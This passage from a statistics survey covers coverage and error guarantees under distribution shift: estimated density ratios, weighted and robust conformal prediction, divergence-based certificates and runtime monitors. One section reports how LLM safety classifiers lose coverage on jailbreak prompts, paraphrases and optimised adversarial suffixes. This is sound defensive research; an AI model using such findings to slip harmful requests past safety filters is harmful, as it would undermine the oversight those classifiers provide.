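The weighted threshold is deterministic, but it requires the values of T and E_P[w²]. Even if w is a known function, these averages depend on how often P produces inputs with large weights. The developer can bound them using unlabelled source data and set aside part of δ for the chance that the bounds fail. Pournaderi's method uses half of the unlabelled data to choose its settings and the other half to compute the bounds. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs, the second half contains 2.5 members of the rare subgroup on average. For 5,000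 calibration labels, the intervals were 29% wider than those without the guarantee, compared with 19% for rejection sampling, which needs only B. With a million unlabelled inputs and clipped weights, the 29% fell to 12%. Both methods require the developer to know w and an upper limit on it.

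## Estimated density ratios

Developers rarely know the density ratio w, but they can usually estimate it by comparing unlabelled requests from deployment with the validation inputs. Every guarantee that relies on w then also depends on how accurate the estimate is.

### Three ways to estimate w

The most common method trains a detector to tell source inputs from target inputs. Suppose the developer pools n inputs from P with m inputs from Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pooled input x came from Q is

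$$d(x)=\frac{m\,q(x)}{n\,p(x)+m\,q(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}.$$

If the filter's developer pools 10,000 validation requests with 5,000 deployed ones, the pool contains 500 technical requests from validation and 1,500 from deployment. A technical request in the pool therefore has a 0.75 probability of coming from deployment, or odds of 3. Multiplying these odds by n/m = 10,000/5,000 = 2 gives the correct weight of 6. Tibshirani and colleagues omit the factor n/m, which cancels in weighted conformal prediction but not in an importance-weighted error rate.

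Converting probabilities to odds magnifies small errors when d(x) is close to 1. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the true probability is 1 − ε and the detector outputs 1 − ε². With ε = 0.01 and samples of equal size, the detector is off by less than one percentage point, but the estimated weight is 9,999 instead of 99. To avoid such weights, *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021) uses the detector's output only to sort inputs into five groups. It then trains a separate model in each group without weights, because the source and target inputs within a group are roughly alike.

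Kernel mean matching skips the detector and looks for weights that make the source sample resemble the target sample. It describes each input by a long list of features φ(x), and chooses weights w₁, …, wₙ for the source inputs x₁, …, xₙ to minimise

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\varphi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi(\tilde x_j)\Big\|^2,\qquad 0\le w_i\le B,$$

where x̃₁, …, x̃ₘ are the target inputs. The weights must also average close to 1. If the only feature were whether a request is technical, the method would choose weights that raise the technical share of the source sample from 5% to 30%. In practice, a kernel (a formula for the similarity of two inputs) stands in for the features, so the list can be infinitely long. The minimised distance, before squaring, is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the largest gap between the two samples' averages over a class of smooth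 functions.

Direct ratio fitting chooses a function ŵ that is as close to w as possible. This sounds circular, but the importance-weighting identity removes the unknown w from the part that matters:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[(\hat w-w)^2]=\mathbb{E}_P[\hat w^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat w]+\mathbb{E}_P[w^2].$$

The last term is the same for every ŵ, and the developer can estimate the other two from unlabelled inputs. Least-squares importance fitting uses this fact. Another method, KLIEP, maximises the average logarithm of ŵ over the target inputs while keeping its average over the source inputs at 1. *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) fits the ratio directly to avoid the instability of detector-based weights.

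### An easy case

In the airfoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights with two detectors. One was logistic regression, which assumes that the log odds are a linear function of the input variables. The other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and makes no such assumption. Average coverage was 91.0% with each, about the same as with the true weights.

The experiment's design made the weights easier to estimate. There were only five input variables, and the logarithm of the true weights was a linear function of them, exactly as logistic regression assumes. In about 2% of cases the random forest's estimated probability was exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so the experimenters limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even with these limits, some of its prediction intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression.

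### What an estimation error costs

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, show how much coverage weighted conformal prediction can lose when it uses ŵ in place of w:

$$\text{coverage under }Q\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big|\hat w(X)-w(X)\big|.$$

To see why, suppose that the developer fits ŵ on separate data and scales it to average 1 under P, which leaves the prediction sets unchanged. Then q̂(x) = ŵ(x)p(x) defines a distribution of inputs, Q̂, whose exact density ratio to P is ŵ, so the sets have coverage of at least 1 − α for inputs from Q̂. Replacing Q̂ with Q changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of |q̂(x) − q(x)| over all inputs, or half the average absolute error of the weights under P.

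Suppose the filter's developer believes that 25% of deployed requests are technical, but the true share is 30%. The estimated weights are then 5 and 0.789 instead of 6 and 0.737. Their average absolute error is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053, or 0.10, and coverage could fall by up to half that amount, from 90% to 85%. The loss would be that large only if the sets always missed the correct label on technical requests and never missed it on ordinary ones. If coverage on the two kinds of request differs by ten percentage points, the loss is half a percentage point.

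The same bound applies to an importance-weighted error rate, since a mistake is also an event. But an allowance of five percentage points is far more damaging there, because it exceeds the filter's error rate of 3.7%. The estimate would actually be off by less than that. With a technical share of 25%, the developer would expect an error rate of 3.25%, which is 0.45 percentage points too low.

Using no weights is equivalent to setting ŵ = 1. For the filter, the bound then allows a loss of 25 percentage points, so even the rough estimate of 25% technical requests improves the guarantee considerably. With only two kinds of request, the developer can also judge how good the estimate is. Counting technical requests among 10,000 validation inputs and 5,000 deployed ones typically leaves a possible loss of about one percentage point. With hundreds of variables, the developer cannot judge the estimate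 from such simple counts, and calculating the bound requires the unknown w.

### Double robustness

Poor weights do less harm when the prediction model is good. Lei and Candès use a score for numerical outcomes that measures how far the outcome lies outside an interval predicted by the model. If the model is right, the outcome falls inside its interval with probability 1 − α for every input. The intervals then need almost no adjustment, whatever weights the calibration scores receive. Lei and Candès prove that the method is doubly robust, meaning that, under some technical conditions, coverage approaches at least 1 − α in large samples if either the weights or the model's intervals become accurate.

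The method was tested on simulated medical treatments, with treated patients as the source and all patients as the target. Each patient's weight was inversely proportional to their estimated chance of treatment. Coverage was close to the intended 95% with both 10 and 100 input variables. However, the true chance of treatment was always between 25% and 50%, so the largest correct weight was at most twice the smallest, compared with a ratio of 8.1 for the filter.

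Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, combine the two sources of information in a training-conditional guarantee. For each candidate threshold, they use the source labels to fit ê(x), an estimate of the probability that the prediction set misses the correct label on input x. They average ê over the target inputs and then correct the result using the weighted source examples:

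$$\hat\psi=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat e(\tilde x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(x_i)\,\big(z_i-\hat e(x_i)\big).$$

Here zᵢ is 1 if the set misses the correct label on source example i, and 0 otherwise. If ê and ŵ come from separate data, the average error of this estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\hat w-w)(e-\hat e)\big].$$

The combined estimate's error is zero if either ŵ or ê is correct. When both are slightly wrong, the error involves the product of two small numbers. The same formula works for a classifier's error rate. Suppose the filter's developer again uses a technical share of 25%, and believes that the filter is wrong on 8% of technical requests when the true figure is 10%. Averaging ê over deployed requests gives 3.1%, and weighting the source mistakes gives 3.25%. The combined estimate is 3.6% on average, which is much closer than either to the true 3.7%.

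Qiu and colleagues turn the estimate into an approximate upper confidence bound for each threshold. Among the thresholds where this bound and the bounds for all more cautious thresholds are below α, they choose the one that gives the smallest sets. Their guarantee is asymptotic because no informative guarantee is possible at a fixed sample size when the shift is completely unknown. The miss rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ minus a shortfall, which vanishes as the sample grows if the product of the errors in ŵ and ê shrinks faster than 1/√n.

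The shortfall can vanish very slowly. It is typically proportional to n^(1/4) times the square root of that product. If each error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), the shortfall shrinks like 1/n^(1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. Qiu and colleagues think this result can be improved, and their simulations were more encouraging. With 20 input variables, two of which shifted, the method performed reasonably well from about 2,000 examples. Versions that relied on ê alone or ŵ alone should have met the target miss rate in 95% of trials, but they met it in fewer than 90% even with 4,000 examples.

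Although the estimate ψ̂ is doubly robust, the guarantee generally isn't. If ŵ converges to the wrong function and ê to the right one, ψ̂ still approaches the true miss rate, but its random errors may no longer follow the normal distribution that the confidence bound relies on. Qiu and colleagues compare their guarantee with a different kind of asymptotic guarantee in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022), which allows the miss rate to exceed α by an amount that vanishes in large samples. That paper's prediction sets are usually smaller, but their miss rate may often be slightly above α.

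### The HIV cohort

Qiu and colleagues also tried their method on records from a study in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, which followed people without HIV from 2004 to 2011. They used six variables, including age, sex, marital status and the prevalence of HIV in the community, to predict who would become infected. The source data came from urban and rural communities, and the target data from communities on the edges of towns.

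To make the shift severe, they kept only target communities where fewer than 15% of people with HIV were receiving treatment, which left 1,418 people in the target sample. They trained the model on 10,967 people from the source communities and used another 1,418 for calibration. They hid the target outcomes while building the prediction sets and then used them to measure coverage. The goal was coverage of at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

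| Method | Coverage in the target sample | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ψ̂ with an upper confidence bound | 95.98% | 94.83–96.89% |
| Variant that keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 | 95.42% | 94.20–96.39% |
| Training-conditional method with no correction for shift | 91.89% | 90.35–93.20% |

The airfoil experiment created its target data by resampling the source, but this one did not, so the covariate shift assumption could have failed. The results are some evidence that the assumption was adequate here. But they come from a single calibration sample, which cannot show whether the method would succeed for 95% of such samples. Estimating w was also much easier than it would be for text, because the data had six variables, all divided into categories.

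### When the detector is too good

For text and images, developers usually estimate w from a neural network's representation of each input, which may have thousands of variables. As the number of variables grows, overlap becomes less plausible, and estimating w becomes harder even when overlap holds. If a sample has fewer inputs than variables, a linear detector can usually separate any two groups of inputs perfectly, including two random halves of the same dataset.

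In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested weighted conformal prediction on four classifiers that flag harmful requests to language models. The classifiers represented each request with between 768 and 4,096 numbers. Leong used 300 calibration examples and a coverage target of 90%, estimated the weights by logistic regression, and clipped them to between 0.1 and 10. The shifted data were jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), paraphrased harmful prompts, and prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier.

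The table shows how much weighting increased coverage on the shifted data, in percentage points, compared with the unweighted method. The effective sample size, out of 300, is in brackets.

| Classifier | Jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased prompts | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 16.0 (88) | 39.0 (46) | 2.0 (206) |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0 (300) | 0.5 (300) | 0.0 (300) |
| Llama Guard | 2.0 (300) | 1.5 (300) | 10.0 (300) |
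| ShieldGemma | 7.5 (300) | 0.5 (300) | 6.0 (300) |

Weighting restored little coverage for three of the four classifiers, even where they had lost most of it. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage had fallen from 89% to 17.5%, and weighting raised it by only 1.5 points. For these three classifiers, logistic regression separated the source and target samples perfectly. It estimated that every calibration example had a probability close to zero of coming from the target, so the estimated weights were all close to zero and clipping raised them to 0.1. Because all 300 weights were equal, the weighted calibration scores were the same as the unweighted ones.

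A high effective sample size is a warning sign here. Usually the concern is a low one, which means that a few examples dominate the result. The effective sample size depends only on how equal the weights are, so 300 weights of 0.1 give the maximum value of 300. That value would be reassuring if P and Q were almost identical, but a detector that separates them perfectly suggests that they are very different. The sum of the weights does reveal the problem, since it should be about 300 and is only 30.

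Leong's implementation also hid the failure by giving every new input a weight of 1. The method of Tibshirani and colleagues gives each new input its own estimated weight, which in this case would have been clipped to 10. The input's share of the total weight would then have been 10/40, or 25%. Since this exceeds α = 10%, every set would have contained both labels, and an operator would have seen at once that the calibration data were useless for these inputs. With the fixed weight of 1, the share was only 1/31, so the sets stayed small and usually missed the correct label on the worst shifts. The fixed weight also raised the threshold slightly, which accounts for at least part of the small gains in the table.

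Leong split unshifted inputs at random into groups of 300 and 200 to check how much of the separation was an artefact. For Text-Moderation, the detector was right on 94% of the inputs it had trained on but did little better than chance on others. The estimated weights were therefore mostly noise, and 30% of them were at the lower limit. DeBERTa did not have this problem, and Leong did not run this check on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

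A common remedy is principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the representations vary most. With 32 directions, coverage on jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Llama Guard's effective sample size fell from 300 to 19.6. With 64 directions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both classifiers' weights did. Leong measured the recovery in coverage only on the jailbreak prompts.

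These coverage figures are weak evidence that better weights solved the problem. Every calibration example was benign and every shifted example was harmful, so the test was not a pure covariate shift. One could argue that covariate shift does hold because the full text determines the label, but then overlap fails for every deployed prompt, since the calibration data contain no harmful ones. Either way, reweighting scores for the label "benign" cannot provide information about scores for the label "harmful". Weighting can still raise coverage by raising the threshold until more sets contain both labels. Leong did not measure set sizes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from this. The diagnosis of the collapsed weights is more secure because it does not depend on the labels.

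### Keeping to the region of overlap

Laghuvarapu and colleagues give a bound that takes account of both ways in which weights can fail. They use kernel mean matching to weight the calibration scores and apply a single threshold to all new inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration labels, coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

$$C\cdot\text{MMD}+2\eta+\Big(5+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{ESS}}},$$

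where ESS is the effective sample size and MMD is the discrepancy between the weighted calibration inputs and the target distribution. C and η depend on how smoothly the distribution of scores varies with the input. In Leong's experiment the last term would have been as small as possible, but the weights would have left the MMD unchanged and therefore large.

The bound is more useful as an explanation than as a certificate, because C and η are unknown. The last term is also large. With δ = 5%, it is 20 percentage points at an effective sample size of 1,000 and falls to one point only at about 390,000.

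If some target inputs lie far from all the source data, no weights of moderate size can make the two samples match. The selective version of the method therefore also gives each target input a number aⱼ between 0 and 1, and minimises

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\varphi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\varphi(\tilde x_j)\Big\|^2,$$

subject to a minimum average for the aⱼ, which was 0.5 in the experiments. Inputs that the source data cannot match tend to get values near 0. The method discards them, recomputes the weights for the rest, and makes a claim about coverage only for the inputs it has kept.

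The experiments used five datasets of molecules labelled for properties such as toxicity. Each test set was the 15% of molecules in the dataset whose structures were farthest from the average. The next table shows the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, for targets from 50% to 90%. In the table, "density estimation" means estimating p and q separately, in eight dimensions, and dividing one by the other.

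| Dataset | No weights | Logistic detector | Density estimation | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV dataset, which covers molecules that block the virus and is unrelated to the South African cohort, weights from the logistic detector were worse than no weights. The selective version had the smallest gap on every dataset, and its average gap was 55% smaller than density estimation's. Kernel mean matching without selection reduced the average gap by only 19%, so most of the improvement came from leaving out the difficult molecules. Even after selection, coverage on BBB-Martins was off by 21 percentage points on average, so selecting inputs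 that look familiar does not ensure correct weights.

In drug discovery, a chemist can test other molecules instead of the rejected ones. An operator who used the selective version on the filter's traffic would have to send the rejected requests to another check. If the filter classified those requests itself and they made up half the traffic, its error rate on all traffic could be anywhere in an interval 50 percentage points wide.

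## Worst-case error over f-divergence sets

A developer who cannot estimate w reliably may still be able to estimate roughly how far deployed traffic is from the validation data, which is all that worst-case methods need. These methods bound the classifier's error rate over the ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance ρ, the radius, of P. If Q is in this set, the classifier's error rate on Q cannot exceed the bound, even if the labels have changed as well as the inputs. The developer therefore doesn't need w or the covariate shift assumption, but must justify the value of ρ separately.

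### Measuring the size of a shift

The most common distances are f-divergences. Let w be the density ratio of an input together with its label, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. Then

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)].$$

If Q = P, then w is always 1 and the divergence is zero. Otherwise f determines how much each departure from 1 counts. Under covariate shift, w depends only on the input, so the filter's two weights, 6 and 0.737, are enough to calculate every divergence in the table.

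| Divergence | f(t) | Value for the filter's shift |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | 0.25 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | ½(√t − 1)² | 0.062 |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | t ln t | 0.32 nats |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 1.32 |

Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. Here it is 25 percentage points, the increase in technical requests. The other three divergences have no such simple interpretation. All four differ in how heavily they count large ratios. Chi-squared grows with the square of the ratio, KL grows only slightly faster than the ratio itself, and the remaining two, including total variation, grow in proportion to it.

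Some definitions of chi-squared divergence include a factor of ½, so a radius from one paper may be wrong for a formula from another. Cauchois and colleagues use both versions, but their closed-form solution, which contains 2ρ, is correct only for the version with the ½.

### Two coins

An error rate depends only on whether each answer is wrong, so we can replace each example with a binary variable that equals "mistake" with probability p under P and q under Q. This simplifies the search for the worst distribution in the set, which would otherwise have to cover every possible rearrangement of texts and labels.

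By the importance-weighting identity, the average of w among mistakes under P is q/p, and among correct answers it is (1 − q)/(1 − p). Because f is convex, the average of f(w) within each group is at least f of the group's average w. Adding up the two groups gives

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\ \ge\ p\,f\!\Big(\frac{q}{p}\Big)+(1-p)\,f\!\Big(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the divergence between the two coins. The inequality is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that summarising data can never increase the divergence between two distributions. If Q is within ρ of P, the coins are also within ρ of each other, so the error rate under Q is at most the largest q that keeps the divergence between the coins within ρ.

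The bound is also exact. For that largest q, multiplying the probability of every mistake by q/p and the probability of every correct answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives a distribution with error rate q. Its divergence from P equals the divergence between the coins, so it belongs to the set, and no valid bound based only on p and ρ can be lower.

For total variation and chi-squared, solving for the largest q gives

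$$q_{\text{TV}}=p+\rho,\qquad q_{\chi^2}=p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

with a maximum of 1 in both cases. KL has no such formula, and the developer has to solve

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\rho.$$

The left-hand side increases as q rises from p to 1, so bisection finds q. For the filter, p is 1.45%. A q of 10% gives 0.11 nats, which is too low, and 20% gives 0.36, which is too high. The search ends at 18.8%, where the left-hand side is 0.32.

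### What each bound discards

The next table compares the bounds when the developer knows the exact size of the shift. The last column repeats the calculation for a filter that makes a tenth as many mistakes on each kind of request.

| Knowledge of the shift | Filter with a 1.45% error rate under P | Filter with a 0.145% error rate under P |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate under Q | 3.7% | 0.37% |
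| w is at most 6 | 8.7% | 0.87% |
| Chi-squared is 1.32 | 15% | 4.5% |
| KL is 0.32 nats | 19% | 9.9% |
| Hellinger distance is 0.249 | 21% | 15% |
| Total variation is 0.25 | 26% | 25% |

The limit of 6 on w doesn't specify which inputs became more common, and the four divergences don't specify even that limit. The real shift makes nothing more than 6 times as likely as under P, but the worst distribution in the chi-squared set makes each mistake 10.5 times as likely. The factor is 13 in the KL set and 18 in the total variation set.

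The divergences also do not distinguish changes in inputs from changes in labels. A change in the mix of ordinary and technical requests alone could not raise the filter's error rate above 10%. The higher figures in the table allow for changes that raise the error rate within each kind of request, such as different texts or a new policy on what is acceptable.

The choice of divergence matters most for a good classifier, as the last column shows. When mistakes are rare, concentrating probability on them requires very large ratios, which increase the chi-squared divergence sharply. The chi-squared bound therefore falls towards zero with p, roughly in proportion to √p. The KL bound also falls to zero, but much more slowly. The total variation bound is always 25 percentage points above p, and the Hellinger bound never falls below 12%, even for a classifier that made no mistakes under P.

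Those two divergences have an advantage when Q includes inputs that P never produces. If 1% of the deployed requests are in a language absent from P, KL and chi-squared are infinite, so no set of finite radius around P includes Q. Total variation only rises from 0.25 to 0.257. Its bound allows for the classifier failing on every request in the new language, as a valid bound must.

The developer also doesn't know p, but can substitute its Clopper-Pearson upper bound because the worst q rises with p. With 29 mistakes in 2,000 labels, p is at most 1.97% with 95% confidence, and the bounds become 18% for chi-squared, 21% for KL and 27% for total variation. More labels would lower these bounds only to the figures in the table, and to lower them further the developer needs to know more about the shift.

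### A certificate for large image classifiers

An early attempt to apply such bounds to large neural networks came from Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*. Earlier certificates, mostly for sets based on the distance between inputs, required smooth models and became intractable or uninformative for large networks. Weber and colleagues used the Hellinger distance instead and treated the network as a black box. For a Hellinger distance of at most ρ, the error rate under Q is at most

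$$p+2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\,p(1-p)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2p),$$

provided that ρ² is at most 1 − √p, the point at which the bound reaches 100%.

The proof treats the square roots of the two probability densities as unit vectors. The Hellinger distance determines the angle between them, which limits how much an average can differ between P and Q. For error rates, the result is identical to the two-coin bound. The general version covers any loss with a known maximum and uses the loss's mean and variance under P.

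The finite-sample version bounds the mean with Hoeffding's inequality and the variance with a related inequality. Substituting these bounds into the formula for the filter, with 2,000 labels and δ = 0.05, gives a bound of 27%. Using the Clopper-Pearson bound for p instead gives 23%, so there is no reason to use the looser bound for error rates.

They computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on ImageNet, and for language models on restaurant reviews and sentence pairs, all with 99% confidence. They describe the ImageNet certificate as the first non-vacuous one at that scale, a modest standard that any bound below 100% meets. For a classifier that is wrong on 16% of images, the formula gives 28% at a Hellinger distance of 0.1, 41% at 0.2 and 55% at 0.3, before allowing for sampling. The filter's shift has a distance of 0.25, so the certificate is informative only for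 considerably milder shifts.

One experiment compared the bound with real error rates under 100,000 random changes in class frequencies, for a set of small photographs and for the reviews. The error rates stayed clearly below the bound. This gap is expected because random changes rarely favour exactly the examples that a classifier gets wrong.

The certificate came much closer to the actual error rate in a test on coloured digits. In the source data, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the classifier learned to rely on colour. The experimenters then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If the classifier is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, its error rate equals the share of swapped digits, and the certificate gives the same figure. It was tight because this experiment is the worst case, in which all the added probability falls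 on inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### Prediction sets at a raised level

Cauchois and colleagues apply the two-coin argument to conformal prediction, with a coin that comes up "covered" when the prediction set contains the correct label. Suppose a threshold gives coverage β under P. The lowest coverage it can have under any distribution in the ambiguity set is

$$g_\rho(\beta)=\min\Big\{z:\ \beta f\Big(\frac{z}{\beta}\Big)+(1-\beta)f\Big(\frac{1-z}{1-\beta}\Big)\le\rho\Big\}.$$

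The developer calibrates at the level β = g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α), where this lowest coverage equals 1 − α, instead of at 1 − α. The highest threshold that any distribution in the set could require is therefore the quantile of the source scores at this higher level. The level depends only on f, ρ and α, not on the model or the distribution of scores.

Their main theorem also describes what happens when the radius is wrong. Let ρ* be the true divergence between the scores under Q and under P, and let ρ be the radius that the developer used. With n calibration examples, coverage under Q is at least

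$$g_{\rho^*}\!\left(\frac{\lceil n\,g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\right).$$

If ρ* is at most ρ, this is 1 − α minus a term proportional to 1/(n + 1), and raising the level slightly further removes that term. The guarantee is marginal, like that of ordinary conformal prediction. If ρ* is larger than ρ, coverage falls gradually below the target. For example, if the filter's developer aims for 90% coverage and assumes half the true chi-squared divergence, coverage in large samples is still at least 86%.

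The raised level can require many calibration examples. To guarantee 90% coverage, the filter's sets may miss at most 0.67% of correct labels under P with chi-squared, or 0.15% with KL. A finite threshold then requires at least 150 calibration examples with chi-squared, or about 650 with KL. If w were known to be at most 6, the sets could miss 1.67% of correct labels under P, and 59 examples would be enough. With total variation or the Hellinger distance, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage, because even one that never missed a correct label under P could miss 25% or 12% of them, respectively, under Q.

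Smaller shifts require a smaller adjustment. In one experiment, Cauchois and colleagues fixed the chi-squared radius at 0.01, which raises a 95% level to about 97%, and tilted the inputs of nine regression datasets along the direction in which they varied most. On five datasets where standard conformal prediction fell short of 95%, the adjusted intervals kept average coverage above 95%. The actual divergences were between 0.02 and 0.05 on four of these datasets and 3.65 on the airfoil data, so the guarantee did not apply to any of the five. Coverage held because the tilts did not concentrate on the examples with the largest scores. The result is encouraging for shifts of this kind, but it is little evidence about shifts that do concentrate on those examples.

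### Monitoring aircraft and robots

Engineers often test a machine in a simulator and then run it in the real world, where it behaves somewhat differently. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses the raised level to predict whether a running machine will meet its safety requirements. The simulator provides the source distribution P, and the deployed machine follows Q.

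The method works as follows:

1. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time. One example is that an aircraft's altitude must stay at or above 60 feet for 105 time steps.
2. The logic assigns each complete trajectory a number that is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and larger if it does so by a wider margin. For the altitude rule, this is the lowest altitude minus 60.
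3. A neural network observes the start of a trajectory and predicts the rest. The score is the predicted margin minus the actual one, so a large score means the prediction was too optimistic.
4. The scores of simulated trajectories provide a threshold at the raised level. If the predicted margin minus this threshold is positive, the monitor reports that the machine will meet the requirement, with a failure probability of at most α.

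Zhao and colleagues measured the shift by total variation, for which the raised level is 1 − α + ρ. The theorem above excludes total variation because it requires f to grow faster than linearly, but the two-coin argument gives this level directly. Once ρ reaches α, the level is 100% and the threshold is infinite. A monitor with an allowed failure probability of 20% can therefore tolerate only a total variation below 0.2, and running more simulations does not raise this limit.

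In an example based on an F-16 simulator, the experimenters added random noise to the altitude at each step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the source data and 3.5 feet in the target data. They estimated a total variation of 0.142 between the scores, so they raised the level from 80% to 94.2% for α = 20%. Over 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration trajectories each, only the adjusted method reached the intended 80%.

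The radius in this example applies to the scores, although the formal assumption concerns whole trajectories. The noise is independent at each of the 106 steps, so small differences accumulate, and the total variation between whole trajectories is at least 0.47. With that radius, the threshold would have been infinite. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between scores is never larger than the divergence between trajectories, and it can be much smaller. The theorem requires a bound only on the divergence between scores, but measuring this divergence directly requires some complete trajectories from the deployed system, which the experimenters had.

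Another test used a robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector and must move slowly near the inspector. Shifting the box's range of starting positions by one centimetre along each axis changed the distribution of scores for the full requirement by a total variation of 0.051. A second version of the monitor also shows which part of the requirement is at risk, and when. An earlier version had divided the failure probability α among the time steps. With 13 steps and α = 0.2, each step would get 0.015, far less than the estimated shift of 0.076, so no finite threshold would exist. The second version avoids dividing α by calibrating the largest normalised error over all steps.

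*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of machines. Requirements can refer to the links between machines, such as requiring a drone to always be within a given distance of another that meets some condition. In the drone simulations, the target swarm flies at a reference speed of 5.9 instead of 6. Each flight yields a single score for the requirement, however many drones there are, so the number of calibration flights needed depends only on α and ρ.

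### Reweighting first

The filter's bounds are loose mainly because they treat the change in inputs as unknown, although it can be estimated from unlabelled deployment traffic. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) correct for the change in inputs by weighting and use an ambiguity set only for the change in P(y | x), which cannot be estimated without labels. They assume that the divergence between Q(y | x) and P(y | x) is at most ρ for essentially every input x.

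The resulting prediction sets combine two earlier methods by using the weighted threshold of Tibshirani and colleagues at the raised level g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α). The proof applies the two-coin argument to each input, showing that its coverage under the new labels is at least g_ρ applied to its coverage under the old labels. Since g_ρ is convex, the same inequality holds for the averages over Q's inputs. The weighted method guarantees average coverage of at least g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α) under the old labels, so average coverage under the new labels is at least 1 − α.

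The same reasoning works for error rates. Suppose that, besides the change in traffic, the labelling of each kind of request has shifted by up to 0.01 nats of KL. Weighting the validation data to match the new traffic gives an error rate of 3.7%, and the worst case within 0.01 nats of that is 6.7%. A single ambiguity set covering both changes would give a bound of 19%, because their KL divergences add up and the set would need a radius of about 0.33 nats.

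If the developer estimates the weights, estimation errors reduce coverage by the amount in Lei and Candès's result multiplied by the slope of g_ρ. For a KL radius of 0.01 and a 90% target, the slope is about 1.25, so the reduction in coverage could be about a quarter larger than without the ambiguity set. Ai and Ren also give a doubly robust version for cases where the weights are hard to estimate.

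A simulation compared the methods on data with 50 input variables, 1,000 calibration examples and a target coverage of 90%. Standard and weighted conformal prediction both covered less than the target. The method of Cauchois and colleagues was far too cautious and often gave infinite intervals. For the largest change in inputs, its radius should have been 0.65 nats, and a finite threshold at that radius requires about 17,000 calibration examples. The combined method achieved almost exactly 90% coverage when ρ was set to its true value of 0.01.

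That result was near-perfect because the simulation used exactly the two-coin worst case for 90% coverage at a radius of 0.01. The change in outcomes made errors beyond a certain size 1.59 times as likely, raising their probability from 6.3% to 10%. The simulation therefore confirms that the method is no more conservative than necessary against the worst shift, but coverage would have been higher under a less harmful shift at the same radius.

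A test on US census data used existing differences between two states instead of a designed shift. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with New York as the source, South Dakota as the target and a coverage target of 80%. Weighting improved on the standard method but still missed the 80% coverage target, which suggests that the relation between the recorded traits and income differs between the two states. The single ambiguity set again gave needlessly large prediction sets. The combined method reached about 80% coverage for a wide range of radii up to 0.04 nats, without using any South Dakota incomes for calibration.

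## Worst-case error over Wasserstein and Lévy-Prokhorov sets

MNIST digits have exactly black backgrounds, so if a new scanner made every pixel one step brighter on the scale from 0 to 255, no deployed image could have appeared in the validation data. The f-divergence bounds would then all be 100% or not exist. Yet a person would not notice the change, and a reasonable classifier would probably make about the same mistakes as before. An f-divergence depends only on how often each exact input occurs, not on how similar different inputs are. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the examples have moved.

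### Couplings and the choice of distance

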